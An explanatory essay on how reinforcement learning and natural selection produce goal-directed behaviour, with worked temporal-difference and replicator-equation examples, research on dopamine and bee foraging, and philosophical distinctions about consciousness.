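# Reinforcement learning and natural selection as models of goal-directed behaviour, and what they say about the origin of experience

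## What is to be explained: behaviour, the uses of consciousness, or experience itself?

Natural selection and reinforcement learning are the two best understood processes by which purposeful behaviour arises without a designer. Natural selection changes populations over many generations, while reinforcement learning changes an individual within its lifetime as it learns which actions bring reward. Together they explain much of why animals look for food, avoid harm and stay alive. It is much less clear whether they also explain why some of these animals feel anything, partly because "explaining consciousness" can mean several different tasks. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) cite a count of more than 200 approaches to consciousness and warn that researchers may be talking past each other. The example of a foraging bee helps to distinguish these tasks.

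### A bee at the feeder

Bees collect nectar for fuel and pollen for protein, which is needed mainly by the larvae, the young workers and the queen. Konzmann and Lunau (2014), in *Divergent Rules for Pollen and Nectar Foraging Bumblebees*, followed 48 marked workers in a laboratory colony and found that 41 of them collected both. Given sugar solutions of several strengths, the bees emptied the strongest first in all 76 trials, and by then they had drunk only 7% of the rest. They were less selective with pollen. They emptied the feeder containing pure pollen first, but then emptied every blend of pollen and cellulose powder too, and rejected only the pure cellulose. This is probably because a bee can taste sugar directly, whereas the protein in a pollen grain is enclosed in a tough wall.

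Predators also hunt at flowers. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Fearful Foragers*, gave Asian honey bees a choice of three feeders, with 15%, 30% and 45% sugar. They then tethered a live hornet above each of the two sweeter feeders, using a small species at the 30% feeder and a species four times as heavy at the 45% feeder. Without hornets, the bees favoured the sweeter feeders. With hornets, individual bees visited the sweetest feeder less and the weakest, safe one more. They did not visit the middle feeder less, so they apparently accepted the danger from the small hornet to get fairly sweet food. Whole colonies were more cautious and sent fewer foragers to both dangerous feeders. In a separate test, the bees did not avoid a feeder with a harmless butterfly, so they were not simply avoiding large insects.

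Tan and colleagues call this fear, but they define fear as wariness and avoidance of a predator, and nothing more. That is a sensible definition for ecologists. A plant whose pollinators stay away sets less seed, whatever the pollinators feel. But it covers only one of the things one might want to know about the bee:

- Its behaviour: why does it act in ways that tend to keep it, and its colony, alive?
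- The uses of consciousness: if the bee has any conscious states, what do they contribute to spotting the hornet, remembering it or weighing it against the sugar?
- Experience itself: is there anything it is like to be the bee and, if there is, why?

We could fully explain a bee's behaviour and still not know whether it has experiences. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews some suggestive findings. After robotic crab spiders had briefly trapped them, bumblebees rejected some safe flowers, as if they had imagined a spider there. Bees that had just found an unexpected drop of sugar water were quicker to approach a target of ambiguous colour, which looks like optimism. Bees also repeatedly rolled small balls without getting food for it. Chittka and colleagues think the evidence makes experience in insects increasingly probable, though not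 formally certain. They also give a good reason to be careful about inferring experience from behaviour. Many animals stop trying to escape from something unpleasant after it has repeatedly proved inescapable, which looks a lot like despair, but cockroaches do this even without their heads.

### Selection, learning and reward

The vocabulary for the bee's behaviour comes from biology and the theory of learning, and none of it presupposes experience.

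An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring or genes to later generations. Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants differ in fitness. Suppose some bee colonies produce workers that leave sooner when a hornet appears. If these colonies produce more new colonies than others do, and the new colonies inherit the tendency, later populations will contain a larger share of wary bees, even if no bee intends this or knows about it.

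Learning is a change in what an animal does, or can do, because of what has happened to it. In reinforcement learning, the animal learns which actions to take from a signal that scores their results. This reward signal may be a number in a mathematical model or neural activity that plays the same part in a brain. It is defined as what the learner's choices come to increase, so the learner need not enjoy it. In the honeybee's brain, a single neuron called VUMmx1 responds to sugar. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* describes an experiment in which the researcher made this neuron fire instead of giving the bee sugar, and the firing replaced sugar in teaching the bee about an odour. The bee learned about a smell rather than which action to take, but the experiment shows that a reward signal can be as small and physical as the firing of one neuron.

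Reward and fitness are different quantities. The protein in pollen matters a great deal to a bumblebee colony's larvae, and so to the colony's fitness, but foraging bees seem unable to sense how much protein they are getting.

Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, as in pleasure or pain. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, provisionally defines it as the goodness or badness of psychological states. Writers differ over whether a state must be felt to have valence. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, for instance, uses the term for states that influence motivation, learning and action, without assuming that the animal feels them. A bee facing a hornet could be in a negative state of this kind whether or not it has experience. It takes a separate argument to show that a state with negative valence in this sense also feels bad.

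### Experience and access

A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the organism to be in it, such as tasting honey or having a sting on the thumb. A thumbtack presumably has no such states. Phenomenal consciousness is more plainly called "experience". Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define it without circularity and says that one can only point to it.

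Block mainly wanted to distinguish experience from what he called access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning, the rational control of action and speech, though he does not require speech because he wants chimpanzees to qualify. Someone who sees that it has started to rain can conclude that the washing will get wet, fetch it and tell the neighbours. Access consciousness covers all of this, but not how the rain looks and sounds to that person, which is experience. Access is one way to define precisely the functional side of consciousness, which is what conscious states do for perception, memory, choice, learning and report, leaving aside how they feel.

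Block thought that people who conflate access with experience make a specific mistake about what consciousness is for. His example was blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess they can often say correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information unprompted. The mistake is to infer that, because these patients lack both consciousness and the rational use of the information, the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. But the patients lack access as well as (apparently) experience. Access obviously makes information usable, and a further argument is needed to show that experience does this too. Block leaves room for such an argument, since the missing experience might turn out to be the reason why access fails.

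Philosophers dispute whether experience and access can occur without each other. Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight", who has learned to prompt his own guesses, so that he simply finds himself knowing that there is an X in his blind field, with no visual experience of it. That would be access without experience, though no such patient seems to exist. For experience without access, he describes a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block holds that this person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, replied that neither case shows a separation, and that on some contestable but not implausible readings the two terms refer to the same thing. The drill case is hard to settle because the person can report on the earlier noise only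 after gaining access to it.

Later work has not settled the question. Block later argued that we experience more than we can access at any moment. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* reports Morten Overgaard's reply that existing data do not demonstrate this and that doing so would be very hard. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes falling confidence in the idea of two kinds of consciousness, as some researchers turn to profiles of many separate features. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, treat the distinction as conceptual and point out that experience and access may be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

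The relation between access and experience matters a great deal for identifying experience in animals. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, suppose that access builds on experience, which lets them infer experience in an animal from behavioural signs of access. If access can occur without experience, that inference is unreliable.

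### Tinbergen's questions and the two senses of "function"

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of behaviour, distinguished four problems that biologists face with any behaviour. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues apply the same four to consciousness.

| Problem | For a bee that avoids hornets | For consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the bee's eyes and brain turns it away from the feeder? | What neural machinery makes an animal conscious? |
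| Development | How does an individual bee come to avoid hornets? | How does consciousness develop in an individual? |
| Function | How does avoiding hornets help the colony to survive and reproduce? | What does consciousness do for an animal in its natural surroundings? |
| Evolutionary history | Which ancestors behaved this way, and which relatives do? | Which species are conscious, and how are they related? |

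The answers have to be consistent, because the mechanism of consciousness limits which animals can have it. If consciousness depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have, then birds and bees are not conscious. If a basic form of it depends on the brainstem, then most or all vertebrates probably have it. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues complain, with some justification, that consciousness research has dealt almost entirely with mechanism.

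"Function" can mean either a trait's selected effect, which is the effect that led natural selection to spread or maintain it in the past, or its causal role, which is what the trait does now in the organism. Fitch and colleagues illustrate this with feathers. In a flying bird, the asymmetry and curvature of the wing feathers help to produce lift, which is also what selection shaped them for, so the two senses agree. The two senses differ in an ostrich, whose ancestors had wing feathers shaped by selection for flight, but whose own feathers may now help to control its temperature or serve in displays. Feathered dinosaurs existed before powered flight did, so flight cannot be the reason feathers first appeared. Mikhalevich mentions warmth as a possible first use. Biologists call a trait an exaptation when it has taken on a useful job for which selection did not originally favour it.

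Some traits have no selected effect. Hearts spread because they pump blood, and the sound of the heartbeat is a by-product, even though doctors have since found a use for it.

Experience could fit any of these patterns. It might do something useful today even though selection never favoured it for that. Mikhalevich suggests that if selection favoured valence, and valence and experience are separate traits, then experience looks like a by-product. Epiphenomenalism goes further and holds that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. Experience would then have no function in either sense, because selection can favour a trait only through its effects. Fitch and colleagues take up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question about the uses of consciousness: once something has become conscious, "then what happens?"

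### Explaining and redescribing

A theory explains something when it supplies parts and steps from which the thing follows, and when we can use it to work out what would change if one of the parts were different. For example, a refrigerator keeps milk cold because a fluid evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet and takes up heat there, and a compressor then drives the fluid to the back, where it gives off the heat. Anyone who knows this can work out why the back is warm and why the milk spoils when the compressor breaks. Saying that the milk stays cold because a refrigerator is a cooling appliance is true but doesn't help, since it only gives the cooling another name.

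It is easy to fail this test without noticing. If fear just means avoiding predators, then "the bee left because it was afraid" only means "the bee avoided the hornet because it avoids hornets". An explanation would have to describe how the sight of a hornet changes what the bee does next, or how bees came to respond that way.

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, holds that explaining a function, in the sense of a causal role, means specifying a mechanism that performs it. Biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who objected that they had not explained why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene". Similarly, on his view, we explain learning by showing how a mechanism modifies an animal's behavioural capacities in light of information from its environment. He expects this method to eventually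 explain all the functional aspects of consciousness, though he thinks the details will probably take a century or two.

The remaining question, which Chalmers called the hard problem, is why experience accompanies the performance of any of these functions. For the bee, this means asking why detecting the hornet, weighing it against the sugar and flying off feel like anything, if they do. Chalmers argues that no account of functions alone can answer this, while Fitch and colleagues expect the mystery to be solved, as the mystery of life was.

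## How does learning from reward produce behaviour that pursues a goal?

The scientific study of learning from reward goes back to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who shut hungry cats in boxes that opened only when the cat worked a catch. A cat would claw and push at everything until it happened to open the door. Over repeated trials it wasted less time, and eventually it went to the catch almost at once. Thorndike concluded from such experiments that an animal becomes more likely to repeat actions that had pleasant outcomes and less likely to repeat those that had unpleasant ones. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls this principle, known as the law of effect, the foundation of reinforcement learning.

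The law of effect shows how behaviour can come to look purposeful without any foresight. The cat does not need to picture the open door, because past success has made it more likely to press the catch. But if "pleasant" in the law refers to a feeling, nobody can observe it in a cat, and if it just means "whatever makes the cat repeat the action", the law is nearly circular. Modern theories start instead from a reward signal, which evolution has largely determined in animals.

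The law also leaves out how much an animal learns from a given reward. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed that an animal doesn't always connect a reward with whatever came shortly before it. Suppose a rat has learned that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps giving the same food. The rat hears the sound just before food many times, yet learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that animals learn from surprises, and the food is no surprise because the light already predicts it completely.

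In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation, in which the amount learned on each trial depends on the difference between the outcome and what the animal expected. But their model treats each trial as a single unit, so it cannot represent when in the trial the animal expects food.

### The temporal-difference rule

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to events that unfold in time. In their framework, the learner is always in some state, which is its situation as far as it can tell situations apart. In each state it can take certain actions, and its policy is its way of choosing among them. The value of a state is the learner's estimate of the total future reward to be expected from there. Temporal-difference learning improves these estimates with one rule:

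V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the state the learner has just left, and s′ (read "s prime") is the state it has moved to.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates of their values. The arrow means "replace the old estimate with this".
- r is the reward received on the way from s to s′.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. The lower it is, the less a distant reward counts compared with an immediate one.
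- α (alpha) is the learning rate, also from 0 to 1. It sets how much of the error the learner corrects at each step.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. V(s) is what the learner expected, and r + γV(s′) is what it now has reason to expect, given the reward it just received and the state it reached. The error is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if they turned out worse.

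A learner can use a later estimate of value to correct an earlier one because the later estimate draws on more information. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that if value suddenly rises and the rise was predictable, the earlier states must have been undervalued. The learner can therefore correct those estimates immediately, without waiting for the final outcome.

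### A tone, a delay and a drop of juice

Suppose an animal hears a tone, waits through a short delay and then gets a drop of juice. The juice is worth r = 1, and there is no other reward. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so each update corrects half of the error and later rewards count in full. The values of the tone and the delay both start at 0, and the learner updates them in order of time. The value after the juice stays at 0.

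On the first trial, the delay follows the tone. No reward has come and the delay has no value yet, so the tone's value stays at 0. Then the juice arrives. The learner expected 0 and got 1, so it raises the delay's value by half the difference, to 0.5.

On the second trial, the tone leads to a delay that is now worth 0.5. This is 0.5 better than expected, so the tone's value rises to 0.25. The juice is also 0.5 better than expected, so the delay's value rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the tone's value reaches 0.5 and the delay's reaches 0.875.

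The table also shows the error when the tone starts. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so we assume for simplicity that the waiting time before it always has a value of 0. The error when the tone starts then equals the value the tone has already gained.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the delay starts | Error when the juice comes | Tone's value afterwards | Delay's value afterwards |
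|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The surprise has moved from the juice to the tone. Leaving out the juice now produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment it was due. With γ = 0.9 instead of 1, the value of the delay would still settle at 1, but the value of the tone would settle at 0.9 because the tone is one step further from the juice.

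### Credit assignment and the actor-critic design

So far the learner has only made predictions. An animal also has to act, and the reward often comes long after the action that led to it. Working out which earlier states or actions were responsible for a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook whose guest says "great dinner!" The cook doesn't know which part of the cooking to repeat. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and reaches a dead end many steps later. By then it has made several other choices, any of which might have been the mistake.

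Values help with this because they give the rat feedback at every step, even when the food is still far away. Suppose that, from earlier wandering, the rat values a junction at 0.4, the left passage at 0.9, and the right passage, which leads to the dead end, at 0. With γ = 1, turning left immediately gives a prediction error of +0.5, and turning right gives −0.4.

An actor-critic design uses this feedback by dividing the learner into two parts. The actor holds the policy and chooses the actions. The critic estimates the values and works out the prediction error after each step. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely. The critic uses the same error to correct its values. As the actor improves, the critic's estimates have to change too, since a junction is worth more to a rat that usually turns the right way.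 Singh, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* against confusing this critic, which is part of the learner, with the source of the reward.

Very simple forms of learning from reward can produce goal-directed behaviour. Schultz and colleagues describe a rule that repeats an action while the prediction error is positive and otherwise picks a new action at random. This rule was enough to account for how bees forage on flowers that yield varying amounts of nectar. In another simulation, a "creature" stored one number for each of the three colours of block in its arena. The blue blocks contained the most reward and the red ones the least. After some experience, a glance towards a bluer part of the arena produced a positive error, so the creature could use its errors to steer towards the best blocks.

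Animals seem to narrow down gradually which movement led to a reward. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, researchers stimulated a mouse's dopamine-releasing brain cells whenever it made a particular movement. At first the mouse made more of all the movements that resembled the chosen one. With further pairings, it increasingly favoured the chosen one. The same amount of stimulation delivered at random times no longer had this effect.

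### Dopamine and the prediction error

Earlier recordings had given those researchers good reason to stimulate dopamine neurons. Schultz and colleagues had compared the temporal-difference rule with recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. In one task, the monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired a burst at the light but did not respond to the juice.

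The errors in the table changed in the same way. When the monkeys made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their normal rate at the time the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing had happened in between to trigger the drop, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. In a related experiment, juice that came half a second early or late brought back the burst.

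The match was impressive but incomplete, as only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They also responded alike to apple and juice, so the signal conveyed how good the event was but not what it was. Schultz and colleagues recognised that an animal learning from such a signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty.

Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe stronger evidence from later experiments in rats. Researchers used light to make dopamine neurons fire in a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the added cue, which they would normally have ignored. Artificially silencing the neurons had the effect of a negative error. So dopamine can drive learning, at least in these tasks.

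### The dispute over what dopamine signals

In the temporal-difference account, the learner predicts what usually follows a cue. But an animal could also learn what usually comes before a reward, and the two relationships can differ greatly in strength. If a tone sounds ten times an hour and food comes once an hour, always just after a tone, the probability that a tone came before the food is 100%, but the probability that food will follow a tone is only 10%.

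*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that works backward from rewards, storing how often a cue precedes them. To predict how often reward will follow the cue, the learner multiplies that frequency by the overall ratio of rewards to cues, which in the example gives 1 × 1/10, or 10%. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what caused it.

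Jeong and colleagues compared the two accounts in eleven tests, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the mouse brain where evidence for prediction errors was strongest. In one test, mice new to the experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to the sugar rose in every mouse, even though they had licked eagerly from the first drop. On the prediction-error account, it should have been highest at first and then fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar there. In another test, one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar came. All the mice still learned, although according to the temporal-difference model they should have learned nothing.

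This is strong evidence against the standard version of the model. It is weaker evidence against temporal-difference learning in general, because the predictions depend on how one defines the states. In the juice example, the states were a tone and a delay, but nobody knows how a mouse's brain divides up time. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every possible set of states.

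Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. One group then began to get extra water without warning between these trials, while another group got the same extra water after a different odour. Licking in response to odour A fell in the first group but not in the second. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but much less in the second. A backward-looking learner should have treated the two cases alike, because odour A now came before only half of the rewards in both groups.

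Qian and colleagues could explain this by giving the time between trials a value. In the juice example, this value was 0. If water may come at any moment, waiting already has some value, so odour A adds less to it. If another odour always comes before the extra water, waiting without that odour is worth less, so odour A keeps most of its effect.

Two studies from 2026 again favour the backward-looking account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to connect a tone with sugar. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn when trials were about 60 seconds apart, but only about nine when they were 600 seconds apart. The total training time was the same, so nine-tenths of the trials at the shorter spacing had apparently made no difference. A standard temporal-difference learner corrects a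 fixed fraction of its error on each trial, so more trials should help it learn. None of the temporal-difference models they tried could reproduce the result, even with a larger α for widely spaced rewards. Their own model predicts it, because it updates the backward association only when a reward comes and gives more weight to rewards that are further apart. The proportional relationship did not hold with an hour between trials, when the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the 1.3 that exact proportion would have given.

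In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half of the time. Some of the mice then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. When the sugar returned, they relearned within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. Other mice also heard tone B, which still led to sugar, during the trials of tone A without sugar. These mice later relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it. Sugar that came without tone A had apparently erased the memory. When the researchers suppressed dopamine as the sugar arrived, the memory survived.

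In Qian and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mice returned to their earlier level of licking in response to odour A as soon as the unannounced water stopped. But odour A had still been followed by water 75% of the time while the extra water was coming, so the mice had never stopped receiving water after the odour, and the two findings do not clearly conflict. Each side now has results that the other side's current models fail to reproduce. The results are also hard to interpret because most of these experiments use licking to measure what a mouse has learned, and *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) presents evidence that licking follows the size of the dopamine response more closely than it follows value. Dopamine may therefore affect behaviour directly, as well as through learning.

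Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to greatly improve the temporal-difference account or to abandon it. They also describe a third possibility, that dopamine signals prediction errors about many features of the world besides reward. For instance, dopamine responds when one reward replaces another of about the same size. The dispute does little to reduce the importance of surprise, since even the model of Jeong and colleagues includes prediction errors about how often events occur.

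### Model-free and model-based learning

The learner in the juice example learns that the tone is worth 1, but not that the tone leads to juice. The same number could have come from food or water. This is model-free learning, in which the learner stores how good its states or actions have proved to be, without storing what they lead to. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and uses this to work out how good an action would be now.

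Model-based and model-free learners respond differently when the value of a reward changes. Suppose the animal has fully learned the task, and then juice given without the tone makes it ill, so juice is now worth 0. A model-based learner hears the tone, predicts juice and no longer looks forward to it. A model-free learner still gives the tone a value of 1. With the same settings as before, the tone keeps this value throughout the next trial, while the delay drops to 0.5. The tone drops to 0.75 on the trial after that, because the change moves back one step per trial, as it did when the animal first learned the task.

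Model-free learning takes little computation, since the learner only has to look up a number. Model-based learning takes more memory and more computation when choosing, but it copes much better with change. It can also use experience that brought no reward. Edward Tolman and others showed decades ago that what animals learned while exploring freely, without reward, could guide their behaviour later.

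### The outcome-devaluation test

A rat might press a lever because it knows that pressing brings a particular food and it wants that food. Or it might press because earlier rewards have made pressing more likely whenever it sees the lever, as in the law of effect. The rat's ordinary behaviour looks the same in both cases. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two apart, which has become the accepted test of whether an animal acts for a goal or from habit.

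1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also got a second kind of food, which came regardless of what they did.
2. They then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods, by pairing it with illness. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing. For the control group it was the free food.
3. They gave the rats the lever again, but now pressing it produced no food at all.
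4. Finally, they let the rats earn food again, to check that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In step 3, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. Pressing produced no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, and a model-free learner would have slowed down too. A general loss of appetite would not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and both had an aversion to something they had eaten.

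The experimental rats had never received a food they disliked after pressing the lever. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought this food, and that this food was now bad. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether they gave the two foods on separate days or alternated them within each session.

Rats do not always pass the test. After much more training, they tend to keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and earlier exposure to amphetamine can cause this even after little training. The same rat can therefore act for a goal at one stage and from habit at another. People do something similar when they set off towards their old office after moving to a new one.

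A companion test changes the link between the action and the outcome instead of the outcome's value. *Controlling one's world* describes an experiment in which marmosets, a kind of small monkey, learned two actions that each earned a different juice. The researchers then made one of the juices available without any action. Marmosets that were acting for a goal did less of the action that earned this juice, since they could now get it anyway. Using two juices makes this a better test than just giving extra rewards. Qian and colleagues' model shows that free rewards can weaken a learned response just by raising the value of waiting, but this should affect both actions equally if the learner records only how good things are.

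Devaluation also bears on the dispute about dopamine. If the dopamine signal came only from stored values, it should change slowly after a reward is devalued. Dudhabhate and Costa report that it falls immediately for the devalued reward. Some researchers therefore propose that different dopamine neurons use separate values for different kinds of reward. Others think the signal draws on a model of the world.

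### What it takes to have a goal

In a weak sense, behaviour pursues a goal if it tends to reach a certain result from different starting points and if failure corrects it. A model-free learner can meet both conditions. The rat in the maze reaches the food from many places and stops taking turns that don't lead to it. But the rat has stored only numbers and tendencies produced by earlier food, with no representation of the food itself. If the food became poisonous, these would keep sending the rat towards it until it had made the rat ill several times.

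Goal-directed action in the strict sense depends on knowledge of the action's outcome and on that outcome's current value to the animal. This requires model-based learning or something close to it. Adams and Dickinson's rats met this standard, at least before their lever pressing became a habit. A bee's foraging on varying flowers does not show whether the bee is goal-directed in the strict sense, because a very simple model-free learner can forage in the same way. To find out, one would have to change the nectar's value to the bee away from the flowers and see whether the bee still went to them. Even a clear result would show only what the bee knows and how it uses that knowledge, not whether either kind of learning requires feeling.

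## How does natural selection produce purposeful behaviour, and is it a kind of learning?

Learning from reward can explain only behaviour that has had consequences earlier in an animal's own life. But a newborn calf looks for the udder before it has tasted milk. Natural selection explains behaviour like this by what happened to the animal's ancestors.

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, ran a simple simulation of natural selection. They put 2,000 creatures on a grid with plants to eat. An artificial neural network with random settings controlled each creature. Every action used energy, plants restored it, and a creature that ran out of energy died. A creature with enough energy could reproduce, and its offspring got a copy of its network with small random changes. The creatures learned nothing during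 their lives, and the program did not score their performance.

The creatures could also give a neighbour a plant's worth of energy, at a loss to themselves. The researchers made life harder for the young in various ways, such as reducing the energy they got from each plant. The more a young creature gained from being fed, the more feeding evolved, and the more selectively parents fed their own offspring. The benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale), and the relationship was weaker still when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents.

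In the simulation, networks that happened to feed their young left more copies of themselves, because the young carried almost the same network. To anyone watching, the parents would seem to feed their young to keep them alive, although nothing in the simulation had that goal.

### The replicator equation

The simplest mathematical model of selection is the replicator equation:

x′ = x · w / w̄

- x is the share of the population that has a certain variant.
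- w is the variant's fitness, here the average number of offspring of an individual that has it.
- w̄ (read "w bar") is the average fitness of the whole population.
- x′ is the variant's share in the next generation.

Suppose 1% of a population of insects flee sooner than the rest when a predator appears. These wary insects have 1.1 offspring each on average, and the others have 1. For simplicity, the insects reproduce asexually and all offspring resemble their parent. Average fitness is then 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so wary insects make up 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or about 1.1%, of the next generation.

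This tiny change compounds. The ratio of wary to ordinary insects starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. The wary insects become the majority after 49 generations, because 49 is the smallest whole number n for which 1.1ⁿ exceeds 99.

Selection depends on variation. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) shows that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. In the example, average fitness therefore rises about 24 times faster when half the insects are wary than it did at the start, and it stops rising once all of them are wary.

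Natural selection does not have to benefit the population. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a standard example in which pairs of animals compete for a resource worth 2. Two "doves" share it and get 1 each. A "hawk" takes everything from a dove, but two hawks fight and injure each other, which leaves each with −1 on average. Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks, so selection leads to a population with half of each. Every animal then gets 0.5 on average, half of what it would get if they were all doves.

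### The same arithmetic as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is a rule for using evidence to revise probabilities. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. It then divides the result by the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that a coin is fair and gives a 1% chance to the only alternative they consider, that it lands heads 55% of the time. The coin lands heads. This was 1.1 times as probable if the coin is biased (0.55 / 0.5), so the probability of bias rises from 1% to about 1.1%, exactly as the share of wary insects did. The numbers stay the same however long the run of heads continues:

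| Generations, or heads in a row | Share of wary insects, or probability that the coin is biased |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 97 | 99.1% |

If the coin lands tails, the probability that it is biased falls, because tails is 10% less probable if the coin is biased than if it is fair. This corresponds to a generation in which wary insects do 10% worse than the others, perhaps because they wasted time fleeing when there were no predators. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) compares Bayesian updating to natural selection in a fluctuating environment where no new variants arise.

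Some writers conclude that evolution is a form of inference. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, argues that anything that performs a Bayesian update is by definition doing Bayesian inference, and that this includes natural selection. By contrast, *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) finds little in the analogy beyond matching labels.

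The sceptical view is more convincing. Iacovacci points out that many things grow in proportion to their size and compete for shares of a total, and most of them have nothing to do with inference. For example, savings accounts don't infer anything, but if one account's yearly growth factor is 1.1 times another's, its share of their total also follows the table.

The match also holds only in special cases. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) notes that a variant's fitness may depend on the whole population, as a hawk's does, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe it. Mutation regularly introduces variants whose share was zero, but Bayesian updating can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. A sensible person would suspect a two-headed coin after 49 heads in a row, but our observer never could, having given that hypothesis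 a probability of zero. Real populations are also finite, so a useful variant can die out by chance while it is rare.

### A reinforcement learner that follows the same equation

The replicator equation also describes a very simple reinforcement learner, which stores only the probability p of choosing each action. When an action earns a payoff u, the learner updates the probabilities like this:

- For the chosen action: p ← p + αu(1 − p)
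- For every other action: p ← p − αup

As before, α sets the size of the steps. Suppose a rat turns left or right with equal probability, the reward is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and α is 0.1. If the rat turns left, the probability of left rises to 0.53. If it turns right, the probability of left falls to 0.48. On average, the probability of left rises to 0.505.

In general, the probability p of an action with payoff u changes on average by αp(u − ū), where ū is the average payoff at the current probabilities. Actions with above-average payoffs therefore become more common in proportion to how common they already are, as do variants with above-average fitness in a population.

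| Natural selection | Bayesian updating | Simple reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a variant | Probability of a hypothesis | Probability of an action |
| Fitness | Likelihood | Payoff |
| Average fitness | Overall probability of the evidence | Average payoff |

A single rat's path will be more jagged than the average because of luck. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that this jaggedness disappears in the limit of small steps, where the learner follows the continuous-time replicator equation. According to Garrido-Merchán, payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, α must shrink towards zero while the number of trials grows to match, and the result covers only a fixed, finite stretch of the rescaled time.

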